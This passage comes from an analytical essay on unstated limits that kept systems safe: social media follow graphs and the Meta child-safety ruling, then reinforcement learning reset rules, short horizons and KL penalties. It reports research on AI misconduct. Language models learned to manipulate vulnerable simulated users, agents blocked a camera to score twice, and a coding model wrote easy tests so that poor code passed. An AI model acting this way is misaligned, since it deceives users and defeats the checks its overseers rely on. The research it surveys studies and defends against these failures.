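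Other documents in the BBC's report concern ρ, the correlation between engagement and harm in the earlier example. One internal study found that sensitive posts were more likely to get a reaction, especially if they caused outrage, and that the algorithms treated those reactions as a sign that users wanted more such posts. Motyl said that the teams running Reels had an incentive to block safety features because toxic posts got more engagement. This evidence gives good reason to think that ρ was positive for outrage, but it doesn't establish how large ρ was.

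Meta may also have loosened an explicit safeguard at about the same time. A former engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, worked on limiting "borderline" content, which is harmful but legal, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories. He said a senior vice-president ended those limits because Meta was losing to TikTok. If so, the protection was removed knowingly, and any rise in borderline posts has a second possible cause, unrelated to the follow graph.

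The comment data are a poor fit for the third test for an implicit constraint, that no requirement mentions the harm. Meta had rules against bullying and researchers who measured it. At most, nobody had recorded that the follow graph helped limit bullying. Ruofan Ding, who worked on TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, described to the BBC how that can happen. Ding said that engineers saw every post as just an ID number. They relied on the safety teams to remove harmful posts, as the people who build a car's engine rely on others to build the brakes. An engineer in that position has little reason to ask whether the old feed had itself been limiting harm.

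### Suggested accounts and contact between adults and minors

The main source on contact between adults and children is the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, which Judge Bryan Biedscheid issued on 6 August 2026 in the state's lawsuit against Meta. He ruled that Facebook and Instagram had substantially contributed to a public nuisance, which in law means an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The harms were the sexual exploitation of children and damage to their mental health.

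The court found that Meta's systems recommended children's accounts to adult predators, and predators' accounts to children, when the systems predicted that this would lead to engagement. In June 2019 Meta tested what Instagram suggested to users who followed minors. Instagram suggested similar accounts, and it also suggested photographs of teenagers in Explore, a section of the app for discovering new posts. The internal document describing the test also reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In October 2020 an employee wrote in an internal chat that People You May Know, a feature that suggests accounts to connect with, "was responsible for 80% of violating adult/minor connections".

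A chat message is weak evidence for the 80% figure. The judgment quotes one line, with no method, time period or definition of a violating connection. The employee may have been citing a careful analysis or giving a rough impression. Even if the figure is accurate, it needs to be compared with People You May Know's share of all new connections. If that share were also 80%, the feature's connections would be no riskier on average than those that began with a search. It would still be the obvious place to intervene, because most of the bad connections would start there. The 26% figure should likewise be compared with the share of teenagers among the accounts Instagram suggested to ordinary adults.

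The 2019 test is better evidence because it shows how the harm comes about. A system that suggests accounts similar to those a user already follows will suggest children's accounts to someone who follows children, even without any information about that person's motives. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the product was very good at connecting people with their interests, and that it would do the same for someone interested in little girls.

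A recommended post shows a stranger a single post, while a suggested account can add a link to the follow graph. If an adult and a child who don't know each other both accept the suggestion, each can see the other's later posts, even in a feed with no recommended posts. Limiting the feed to followed accounts then no longer keeps them apart.

Features of this kind also belong to the era of follow-based feeds, when companies needed new users to follow people quickly. The 2019 test and the 2020 message came before the 2022 memo in which Facebook's head announced the "discovery engine". The test and the message are therefore poor evidence that opening the feed to strangers' posts increased grooming, but they do support the narrower claim that separation between strangers protects some children and that software built for engagement can remove it.

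WhatsApp, which Meta also runs, offers a partial comparison because it recommends neither content nor people. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that WhatsApp was not a contributing cause of the nuisance. The judge concluded that, for grooming and sextortion (in which a predator threatens to expose intimate images of the victim), the most significant harm came from algorithms connecting adults with adolescents.

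Evidence from the same trial makes the comparison less clear. A psychiatrist who treats victims of sex trafficking testified that social media, including WhatsApp, lets predators from anywhere target children. The state's own representative said sextortion happens mainly on Snapchat, an app best known for private messages. WhatsApp is also encrypted, so outsiders can less easily see what happens there.

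### Experiments on political posts

Randomized experiments avoid many of these problems, because the people in each group differ only by chance. To test the follow graph, an experiment would need to vary which posts can appear in a feed separately from how they are ordered. The most informative comparison would be between a feed that ranks only posts from followed accounts by engagement and one that ranks everyone's posts by the same rule. The best-known experiments instead compare the platform's usual feed with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first.

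*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports a large experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election. Some Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed for three months, in a study with more than 20,000 participants on each app. Those users spent less time on the apps, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. The chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources on both apps and less uncivil language on Facebook. Engagement ranking therefore seems to have reduced one kind of harmful content on Facebook while increasing another.

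This experiment mostly tested ranking. In 2020 Facebook still kept most recommendations from outside a user's connections in separate parts of the app, so both groups' Facebook feeds drew largely from the same pool of posts. The result therefore gives little indication of what happens when the pool grows.

Twitter's algorithmic feed already included many posts from accounts the user did not follow. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came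 from.

Tweets from the algorithmic feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility toward the other political side. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side. They also said they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked. The researchers had expected the algorithmic tweets to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Readers did report feeling happier, but they also reported feeling angrier, sadder and more anxious.

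The study measures immediate reactions to single tweets, so it cannot show whether anyone's views or mood changed lastingly. It also compares a feed that both adds strangers and reorders posts with a feed that does neither, so the added anger could have come from strangers' posts or from moving up the angriest posts by people the user followed.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied longer exposure on the same platform, by then renamed X. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 completed the final survey. About a quarter of the participants were already using the chronological feed, so the experiment could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

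Switching it on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, participants became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favorably. Switching it off changed none of these attitudes. Neither switch significantly affected hostility between parties or life satisfaction.

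A shift in political opinion is not a harm in itself, and whether people see this one as harmful will depend on their politics. The lack of any effect on life satisfaction or hostility between parties counts against the idea that opening a feed to strangers makes adults on X measurably worse off within a few weeks. Effects that take years, or that fall on a few vulnerable users, could still go undetected in a study of this size.

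The experiment also recorded what the two feeds contained. The median post in the algorithmic feed had 933 likes, against 40 in the other feed, as one would expect when a system can search a very large pool for engaging posts instead of taking whatever the user's contacts have just written. In the algorithmic feed, posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often.

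People who switched the algorithm on also started to follow different accounts, especially those of conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that in the chronological feed these people would have seen, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched, an increase of 60%. The algorithm had changed the follow graph, and the change would remain after someone turned the algorithm off. This may explain why switching it off had no effect, although people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure.

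That result complicates every experiment that treats followed accounts as a neutral baseline. If recommendations have already influenced whom people follow, comparing against their chronological feed underestimates the algorithm's long-term effect on them.

| Experiment | Change tested | Adds posts from strangers | Changes the order | Finding on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, 2020 | Facebook and Instagram feeds made chronological | Hardly, on Facebook | Yes | Mixed effects on content, none detected on attitudes |
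| Milli and colleagues, February 2023 | Twitter's algorithmic feed against newest followed posts | Yes | Yes | More anger and more hostility to political opponents |
| Gauthier and colleagues, summer 2023 | X's algorithm switched on or off | Yes | Yes | No significant effect on hostility between parties or life satisfaction |

In the previous section's illustrative model, with ρ at 0.3, a chronological feed has an average harm of 0 because it isn't ranked by engagement. The 30 most engaging posts average 0.34 when drawn from a pool of 100 and 1.27 when drawn from a million. An experiment comparing the chronological feed with the open one would measure the total gap of 1.27. Only the middle feed, ranked by engagement but limited to followed accounts, would show that about a quarter of the gap came from ranking and the rest from the larger pool. Under other assumptions, ranking could account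 for nearly all of the gap, and the experiments on Twitter and X could not be used to distinguish these cases.

Ranking can matter even when the pool of posts stays the same. Gauthier and colleagues describe another experiment on X in which researchers used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down within the existing algorithmic feed. The reordering alone changed how people felt about the opposing party.

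A team from Northwestern University (2026) tested a remedy of this kind, using about 20 million posts over two months. It compared an engagement-based feed and a chronological feed with a third that gave less weight to people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people continued to enjoy the platform. This resembles the delivery firm's plan D, which limited crashes directly and kept much of what the new vans could do.

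### Content about depression and self-harm

Many parents worry about feeds that fill with material about despair, which experiments on adults' political posts don't measure. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, audited TikTok for this over the first seven days of January 2026. They set up 30 new accounts and had a language model operate them. Half began by searching for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half by searching for help with depression. Each account then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day. Ten accounts watched videos about mental health for longer, ten skipped them sooner, and ten watched every video for about the same time.

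Mental health videos made up about 45% of recommendations, or 18 a day, for accounts that lingered on them, compared with 11–13% for accounts that skipped them and 16–20% for passive accounts. The first search had little effect on the number of these videos but did affect the mix. Accounts that had asked for help and then lingered saw more supportive videos than harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress saw more harmful ones. Every group saw some potentially harmful videos, including videos about suicide and self-harm.

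The audit fits the earlier point that ρ can differ between users. When someone keeps watching videos about hopelessness, engagement and harm rise together, and a large pool can supply such videos almost endlessly. The system comes to show fewer of them to a user who skips them, though in a week it never stopped showing them altogether.

The measurements are rough. A language model sorted the videos, and when a person checked 100 of them, the model scored about 0.65 at identifying potentially harmful ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. The "potentially harmful" category was also broad. It consisted mostly of self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", relentless cheerfulness that dismisses real distress. Suicide and self-harm were somewhat less common.

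The audit has no comparison group with a follow-based feed, and including one would have been hard because a new account that follows nobody would see an empty screen. An empty feed offers some protection, but a real teenager would soon follow some accounts, and one who searches for loneliness might choose accounts that post about little else. The audit shows that a feed of strangers' videos can concentrate on one person's distress within days, even if that person follows no one. How often a follow-based feed would do the same is unknown.

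Population figures also don't show whether harm rose when feeds opened to strangers. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court accepted an expert's estimate that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 has a mental health concern that would not exist without social media. Meta's experts disputed that science had shown social media to cause such concerns, and the court found their approach too narrow. But the estimate covers all social media use, so it counts children who use follow-based feeds as exposed too.

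The timing fits poorly with the theory that opening feeds to strangers caused the harm. According to data in the same judgment, major depressive episodes among young people rose at a fairly steady rate from 2009 to 2023, both in New Mexico and nationally. For most of that period, Facebook and Instagram feeds consisted largely of posts from connections. The rise was steeper around the pandemic, when TikTok became popular and Instagram launched Reels. But schools were also closed then, and these figures are not enough to separate the possible causes.

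### Harm that travels between friends

Some harms come from people the victim already knows. School staff told the New Mexico court that Instagram made bullying and fighting among their students worse. One head of school said that a threatening post would draw in large numbers of people because everyone found out about it. The judge noted that teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Meta's apps, but that educators singled out Instagram as the largest source of problems. The judgment attributes this to the unusual emphasis Facebook and Instagram put on relationships between people. The follow graph spreads this kind of bullying because it shows a cruel post to the people whose opinions matter most to the victim. Filling the feed with strangers' videos about unrelated subjects, such as cooking, might even reduce it.

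Extreme political content also reached people through accounts they had chosen. Milli and colleagues cite research which found that viewers often reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many observers had suspected that recommendations led them there step by step. A subscription is a form of following, so a feed limited to followed accounts would have kept showing those channels.

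Evidence from Facebook before it opened its feed to strangers supports the same conclusion. In a 2018 experiment cited by Gauthier and colleagues, people who deactivated their accounts became less politically polarized. Their feeds had consisted mainly of posts and reshares from their connections, so whatever was polarizing them was already reaching them through the follow graph, or in some cases came from the connections themselves.

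In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a minimal social network whose users were language models with assigned political views. The users could post, repost and follow one another, and no engagement-maximizing algorithm ranked what they saw. Three familiar problems still appeared: users sorted into partisan groups, a small elite attracted most of the attention, and posts from the most polarized users spread furthest. The researchers tried six remedies, including a chronological feed, and found only modest improvements. Some remedies eased one problem but worsened another.

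Their explanation is a feedback loop between reposting and following. Users repost what provokes them, reposts bring an author new followers, and those followers then see and repost more of the same. If they are right, the harm builds up in the follow graph, because people keep following accounts whose posts once provoked them. The experiment on X gives this some support from real users, since a few weeks of provocative posts had a lasting effect on whom they followed.

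A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a problem, but not how much of the real problem it explains. Language models that play partisans may react to political posts more predictably than people do, and they have no friends, embarrassment or need for sleep. The three outcomes are also political, so the simulation provides no evidence about whether the follow graph protected children from adult strangers, or a depressed teenager from a stream of videos about despair.

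The evidence that the follow graph protected users is strongest for unwanted contact between strangers, moderate for hostile comments and for feeds that concentrate on a vulnerable person's distress, and weak for political hostility. The follow graph may well have made bullying among classmates worse.

### Writing the limit back in

Lawmakers and courts have begun to restore parts of the old boundary for minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, and California's SB 976, signed that September, both require a parent's consent before a platform can give a minor an "addictive feed", which they define as one that chooses or orders posts using information about the user or the user's device. Without consent, a platform can still show posts from accounts the minor follows, as long as it doesn't use other data about the minor to select or rank them. A teenager's default feed is therefore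 close to a chronological feed of followed accounts. California's law also makes minors' accounts private unless a parent agrees otherwise.

Neither law took full effect immediately. New York's applies 180 days after the state's attorney general, who published a draft in September 2025, issues final rules. That month, a federal appeals court left most of California's law, SB 976, in place against a challenge from NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, but blocked a provision on hiding the number of likes. From 1 January 2027, SB 976 requires platforms to work out whether a user is a minor. Until then, its restrictions apply only to users a platform already knows are minors.

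New Mexico's First Judicial District Court took nearly the opposite approach, refusing the state's requests for changes to Meta's algorithms. The judge called the requests vague and said granting them would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that limits platforms' liability for what users post. The judge also declined to restrict autoplay or infinite scroll, partly because Meta's competitors could have kept those features.

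The order instead governs contact. Instagram must make the accounts of users under 18 private by default. Meta may not recommend a minor's account to adults who are not already connected to it, and those adults may not message the minor. Adults can still search for a child by name, so that relatives can connect. Other provisions hide like counts, stop most notifications at night and during school hours, and cap minors' use at 90 hours a month across the two apps, or about three hours a day. Meta must also pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment.

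Meta had already introduced some of these protections during the case. For five years, the order bars it from weakening them without the agreement of the state or the court. This addresses the problem that a company can relax voluntary safeguards when a competitor gains ground, as the BBC's source said Meta had done with borderline content.

The order covers only New Mexico. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported two days after the ruling that Meta said it would appeal and had no deadline for introducing the new features. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

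The previous section listed four effects of the follow graph. The laws and the order restore different parts of them, and only for minors.

| Effect of the follow graph | New York and California laws | New Mexico order |
|---|---|---|
| Small pool of posts | Mostly restored, unless a parent consents | Not restored |
| Wide spread needs many sharers | Restored for what minors see in such feeds | Not restored for what minors see, but private accounts limit the spread of their own posts |
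| Posts come from known senders | Mostly restored | Not restored |
| Strangers stay apart | Private accounts in California | Restored between adults and minors, except for searches by name |

The first row is marked "mostly" because the feed laws concern personalization. A platform could show every teenager in the state the same list of popular videos by strangers without using any information about them. That list would still be a selection of the most engaging posts from a very large pool, although it could not be tailored to one person's distress. The two definitions also concern posts and other media, so they do not clearly cover a list of suggested accounts, the kind of feature at issue in New Mexico.

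All of these rules depend on knowing who is a child. The New Mexico judge called age verification the key to making the apps safe for adolescents, but found that federal privacy law prevented the court from ordering children to submit personal data to prove their age. The follow graph worked without knowing users' ages, so it kept strangers' posts out of the feed of a 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 as well as it did for anyone else.

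A rule about followed accounts also cannot bring back the follow graph of 2012. A 16-year-old who has used a recommendation feed for three years follows accounts that the feed introduced. Under New York's law, posts from those accounts would fill the new chronological feed, and the teenager would have to unfollow the accounts one by one to change it.

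## Reinforcement learning with reset rules and short horizons removed

Reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, allows cleaner tests than Instagram does. Researchers can change one feature of the training and compare the results, whereas outsiders cannot rerun Instagram with only the follow graph removed. The software, called an agent, takes an action at each step and receives a number, the reward. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end. Over many episodes, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total reward. A reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its value, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, and with γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value.

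Designers decide when an episode ends and how far into the future rewards count, often just to reduce compute and keep training stable. Both decisions can also limit what the agent does.

### Ending the episode when a robot falls

In a standard test, a simulated humanoid robot learns to walk forward as fast as it can. If its torso drops below a set height, the simulator ends the episode and puts the robot back at the start. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of surprising results in machine learning, gives two reasons for this rule: it saves computing time and makes learning steadier. Without the rule, a robot might walk well for ten seconds, then fall and thrash on the ground, losing reward for the energy it wastes. The algorithm judges each early step by all the reward that follows, so the thrashing would count against the good steps.

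The reset rule excludes every gait that keeps the torso near the ground, although neither reason for the rule concerns which gaits are acceptable. Suppose walking earns 3 points per step, sliding along the floor earns 4, and a full episode lasts 1,000 steps. With the rule, a sliding robot's episode might end after 20 steps, leaving it with 80 points, while a walking robot earns 3,000. Without the rule, the sliding robot earns 4,000 points, more than the walking robot.

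Batra and colleagues, who described this case for the survey, removed the height rule to see what would happen. Their algorithm searched for many different gaits and sorted them by the share of time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that a share near zero was impossible. The robot fell over immediately and learned to propel itself with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air while its feet hardly touched the ground.

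Dharna and colleagues compare this to an earlier six-legged robot that flipped onto its back and moved quickly without using its feet. They present that case as a similar exploit, not as the result of removing a reset rule, so only the humanoid shows what behavior the rule had prevented. The humanoid's algorithm also rewarded variety, and an agent rewarded only for speed might not have learned to slide on its hips. The case is a good demonstration of a rule that limited behavior by accident, but the sliding harmed nobody, so it is only a stand-in for a safety problem.

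A limit can also disappear when someone moves a task from the real world into a simulator. The rules of hide-and-seek don't need to mention boundaries or fatigue, because real playgrounds have edges and children get tired. The survey describes an early version of a simulated hide-and-seek game in which the playing area had no edge. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run backward with it forever, so the seekers never saw them. The researchers then added boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the area.

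### A recommender that looks past the next click

Many recommenders have also been limited to learning from a user's immediate response. Such a system gains nothing by changing the user, because any benefit would come later.

Suppose a recommender can choose between option A, which earns a reward of 1 per step forever, and option B, which earns 0.8 on the first step and 1.5 on every later step because the user has changed and now clicks more. The discounted total for A is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1 ÷ (1 − γ). For B it is 0.8 + 1.5γ ÷ (1 − γ).

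| Discount factor γ | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | A |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.18 | A |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.3 | B |
| 0.9 | 10 | 14.3 | B |

The choice flips at γ = 2/7, or about 0.29, so the system does not need to look far ahead. The two options and the value of a click stay the same throughout. Unlike in the feasible-set model, the period over which the system adds up its reward grows.

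The arithmetic doesn't establish whether B is bad for the user. The change could be a growing appetite for outrage or a growing interest in chess. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with another example. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and the system gains 100 points for each one it shows him after that. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing them. With the same numbers and a different story, the influence can look desirable.

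They also show that, under weak conditions, maximizing users' reactions over a long enough horizon always creates some incentive to influence the users. Shortening the horizon helps but can create other incentives of the same kind, so it is an imperfect safeguard.

### How a second training loop reveals the incentive

A team might lose the protection even if it keeps γ at 0. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines how this can happen. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, such as a change in who uses a news app or what those people like. The paper calls an incentive present if some behavior would raise the learner's score. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not pick up that behavior more often than chance, even with ample capacity and training, and revealed if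 it would. In the example above, the incentive to choose B is present but hidden while γ is 0.

To detect the difference, they built very simple "unit tests". In one, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. With γ at 0, the agent should defect every time. Cooperation is a warning sign here because it means the agent is responding to future rewards that its designer meant it to ignore.

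Agents trained in the ordinary way passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many agents side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This outer loop compared agents by their latest reward, which tended to be higher for those that had cooperated earlier. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each was still training with γ at 0 and the reward function had not changed.

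The longer horizon only partly explains the cooperation, which appeared even when the outer loop made its selection after every step. The researchers suggest that an agent cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so selection favors cooperators because they are receiving the benefit of that earlier move. Q-learning, another common method, failed for a similar reason without an outer loop. In three of the five runs shown, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time even with the discount factor γ set to 0, so that setting doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior.

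Krueger and colleagues next built a toy news recommender that tried to predict clicks. Showing a type of article raised a user's interest in it. Users who liked the top article came back more often, while others drifted away. In 20 paired runs, the outer loop made predictions accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. At equal accuracy, the outer loop was associated with more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, it was associated with less. A weak prototype could therefore pass a test that a stronger version would fail.

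The experiment shows that a tuning method can speed up users' drift without any change to the performance measure. It doesn't show how easily real readers change, because the researchers wrote the drift into the environment.

Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner sacrifices reward now to improve its environment, the next learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favors the sacrifice. In the unit tests, this brought cooperation close to the normal level, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. Context swapping did not work in the news experiment.

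A company can create an outer loop without such an algorithm. If engineers train recommenders on the next click but keep whichever version retains the most users after two months, they are selecting for long-term effects. Choosing among a few versions is much weaker than selecting automatically thousands of times, but it still favors recommenders that have those effects.

### Longer horizons in working recommenders

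Short horizons lasted partly because longer ones were difficult to build. *RecoMind* (2025), which describes a way to move very large recommenders to reinforcement learning, lists the cost and risk of converting existing systems as an obstacle. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) adds that data on whether users stay are sparse and slow to arrive, and that it is hard to tell which recommendation affected whether they stayed. Because these reasons concern cost and engineering, the short horizon meets the second test for an implicit constraint, that the feature exists for another reason.

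Both papers describe ways around these obstacles. *RecoMind* optimizes results over a whole visit. The 2026 system learns from signals that appear sooner than retention and help predict it, and it significantly raised engagement and retention in long online tests. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month experiment, with about 12 million users in each group, on Pinterest, an app for saving and sharing images. When the recommender was trained to favor posts that people would return to, clicks on revisited posts rose by about 1–1.4%, with larger gains over seven days than on the same day.

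There is a good case for these changes. Someone who regrets an evening of scrolling may not come back, so retention may reflect a user's interests better than the next click does. The 2026 paper argues that optimizing only for immediate engagement could hurt users in the long run. But retention also rises if the system makes people easier to retain, and we can't tell from the retention rate alone whether that happened or the system served them better.

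A lasting change in what people watch can also come from better data about tastes they already had. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform temporarily promoted one category of content, and users' feeds stayed different afterward. The recommender had rarely shown some users that category, so it had little data showing that they liked it until the promotion. Anyone measuring harm from a longer horizon needs to separate this effect from the creation of new tastes.

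Chatbots raise the same problem. A model's replies influence what a user types next, and *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) argues that people can adapt to a chatbot more than they could to earlier recommenders. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests what a reward for long conversations might favor. In its logs, a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. When a chatbot misrepresented its sentience, the rest was over 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who already want a long conversation may be more likely to start a romantic one. But a training process that rewarded length could exploit the pattern whatever its cause.

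This kind of harm might not show up in average results. Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

### Measuring and penalizing changes in users

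A company that wants the benefits of a long horizon could try to limit the side effect directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed estimating how a recommender would change its users before releasing it. They train a model on records of what people saw and chose, and use it to simulate how tastes would develop under a new system. They then compare the simulated tastes with the users' initial tastes and with the tastes they would develop if recommendations were random, which is a rough substitute for having no recommender.

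They tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. The first column of results below shows engagement. The other two score the same choices by how much the users would have valued them, one using their initial tastes and the other using the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial tastes | Value under random-feed tastes |
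|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but from choices its users would not have valued at the start. The short-horizon system moved users' tastes in the same direction but less far, so a short horizon reduced the problem without removing it. Penalizing departures from the two reference points kept tastes much closer to both, but engagement was 30% lower than with the long-horizon system.

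The simulation favored this result in two ways. Carroll and colleagues designed users who became more predictable in certain regions of taste, which rewarded systems for pushing them there. They also graded the penalized systems on the same measures those systems had been trained to improve. Their learned model of users ranked the long-horizon systems correctly but underestimated the damage. For the system without a penalty, it estimated a value under initial tastes of 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08. A company relying on such a model might correctly identify the worse system but still think it was harmless.

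*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes firm limits, instead of a penalty, on how far a system may move a person's preferences from a baseline, both in total and in any one step. Like the KL penalty in language-model training, these limits measure distance from a reference, but the choice of reference is harder to defend for people. A random feed also influences its viewers, and holding a 14-year-old to their initial tastes would itself be harmful. The paper accepts that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

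### Keeping the horizon short on purpose

A designer could also keep the short horizon and teach the agent to plan some other way. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a method for this called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want.

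In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses actions to maximize the immediate reward plus the expected sum of later rewards. A MONA agent maximizes only r^I + r^A, where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. If the first step of a trick earns reward only later, and the overseer sees no good reason for taking it, training doesn't reinforce it, even if the overseer doesn't recognize the trick.

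In one test, Camera Dropbox, the agent moves around a small grid and should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent with a long horizon learns to block the camera with one box, which removes the reset rule, so the episode continues and the agent can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original project's data that ordinary training ended with this behavior 91.5% of the time. With MONA the figure was 0%, and the agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

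In the second test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which made poor code look good. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests it never saw. In the third test, a model was told to summarize loan applications and decide on them without considering nationality, which predicted the right answer in the data. The model's decisions depended on nationality after ordinary training but not after MONA.

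Farquhar and colleagues designed all three tests to make multi-step hacking possible, and in the programming test they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The results show that the method can work, but they give little idea of how often ordinary training goes wrong. *SpecBench* (2026) suggests that long tasks are a concern. Its measure of reward hacking by coding agents was at most 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code, but reached 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Longer programs also offer more places to cheat, so the length of the training horizon may not be the cause.

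The main drawback of MONA is that an agent can't learn a good plan that its overseer would not have understood. The paper's example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. For this reason, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead. They intended MONA for later systems whose plans people cannot reliably check.

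Letting the agent look a few steps ahead, rather than just one, is a compromise between MONA and ordinary training. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon made the agent more likely to block the camera, but when the overseer's judgments were noisy, the agent needed to look somewhat further ahead to do the task well.

MONA does not prevent tricks that take one step, such as writing code that prints the answers the tests expect. Its protection also depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan test, the hacking returned when approval was based on what a fixed copy of the model went on to decide, because real outcomes were influencing the reward again.

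Having people judge every step would be expensive, so a practical version would probably need a trained model as the overseer. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox. The best version never blocked the camera but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the low figure may be mostly due to too little training. The short training also makes the absence of hacking weak evidence that a learned overseer would stay safe in a full-length run.

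MONA makes the short horizon a written part of the design, so an engineer who wants to lengthen it can find out what it is for. The limit would still need protection from the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues described. If a developer trains several MONA agents and keeps the one with the best final results, the developer is again selecting on real outcomes.

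## The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point

Like MONA, training on human feedback usually includes an explicit limit, in this case a term in the objective that penalizes a language model for moving away from its starting point. Developers added the term to cope with errors in the reward. It may also preserve properties of the starting model that nobody thought to list. In 2025, several teams training models to reason dropped the term because they judged it unnecessary for that kind of training.

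### Training on a proxy reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of a model's responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. This score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and it always contains some error because the data are limited and the judges have biases.

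The usual objective is

E[r] − β × KL(p‖p₀).

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the reference model (usually a frozen copy of the starting model), and E[r] is the average reward of p's responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far p has moved from p₀. It is the sum, over all responses y, of p(y) × log(p(y)/p₀(y)). It equals zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as p favors responses that p₀ rarely gives. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from p₀.

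The model that maximizes this objective is

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z,

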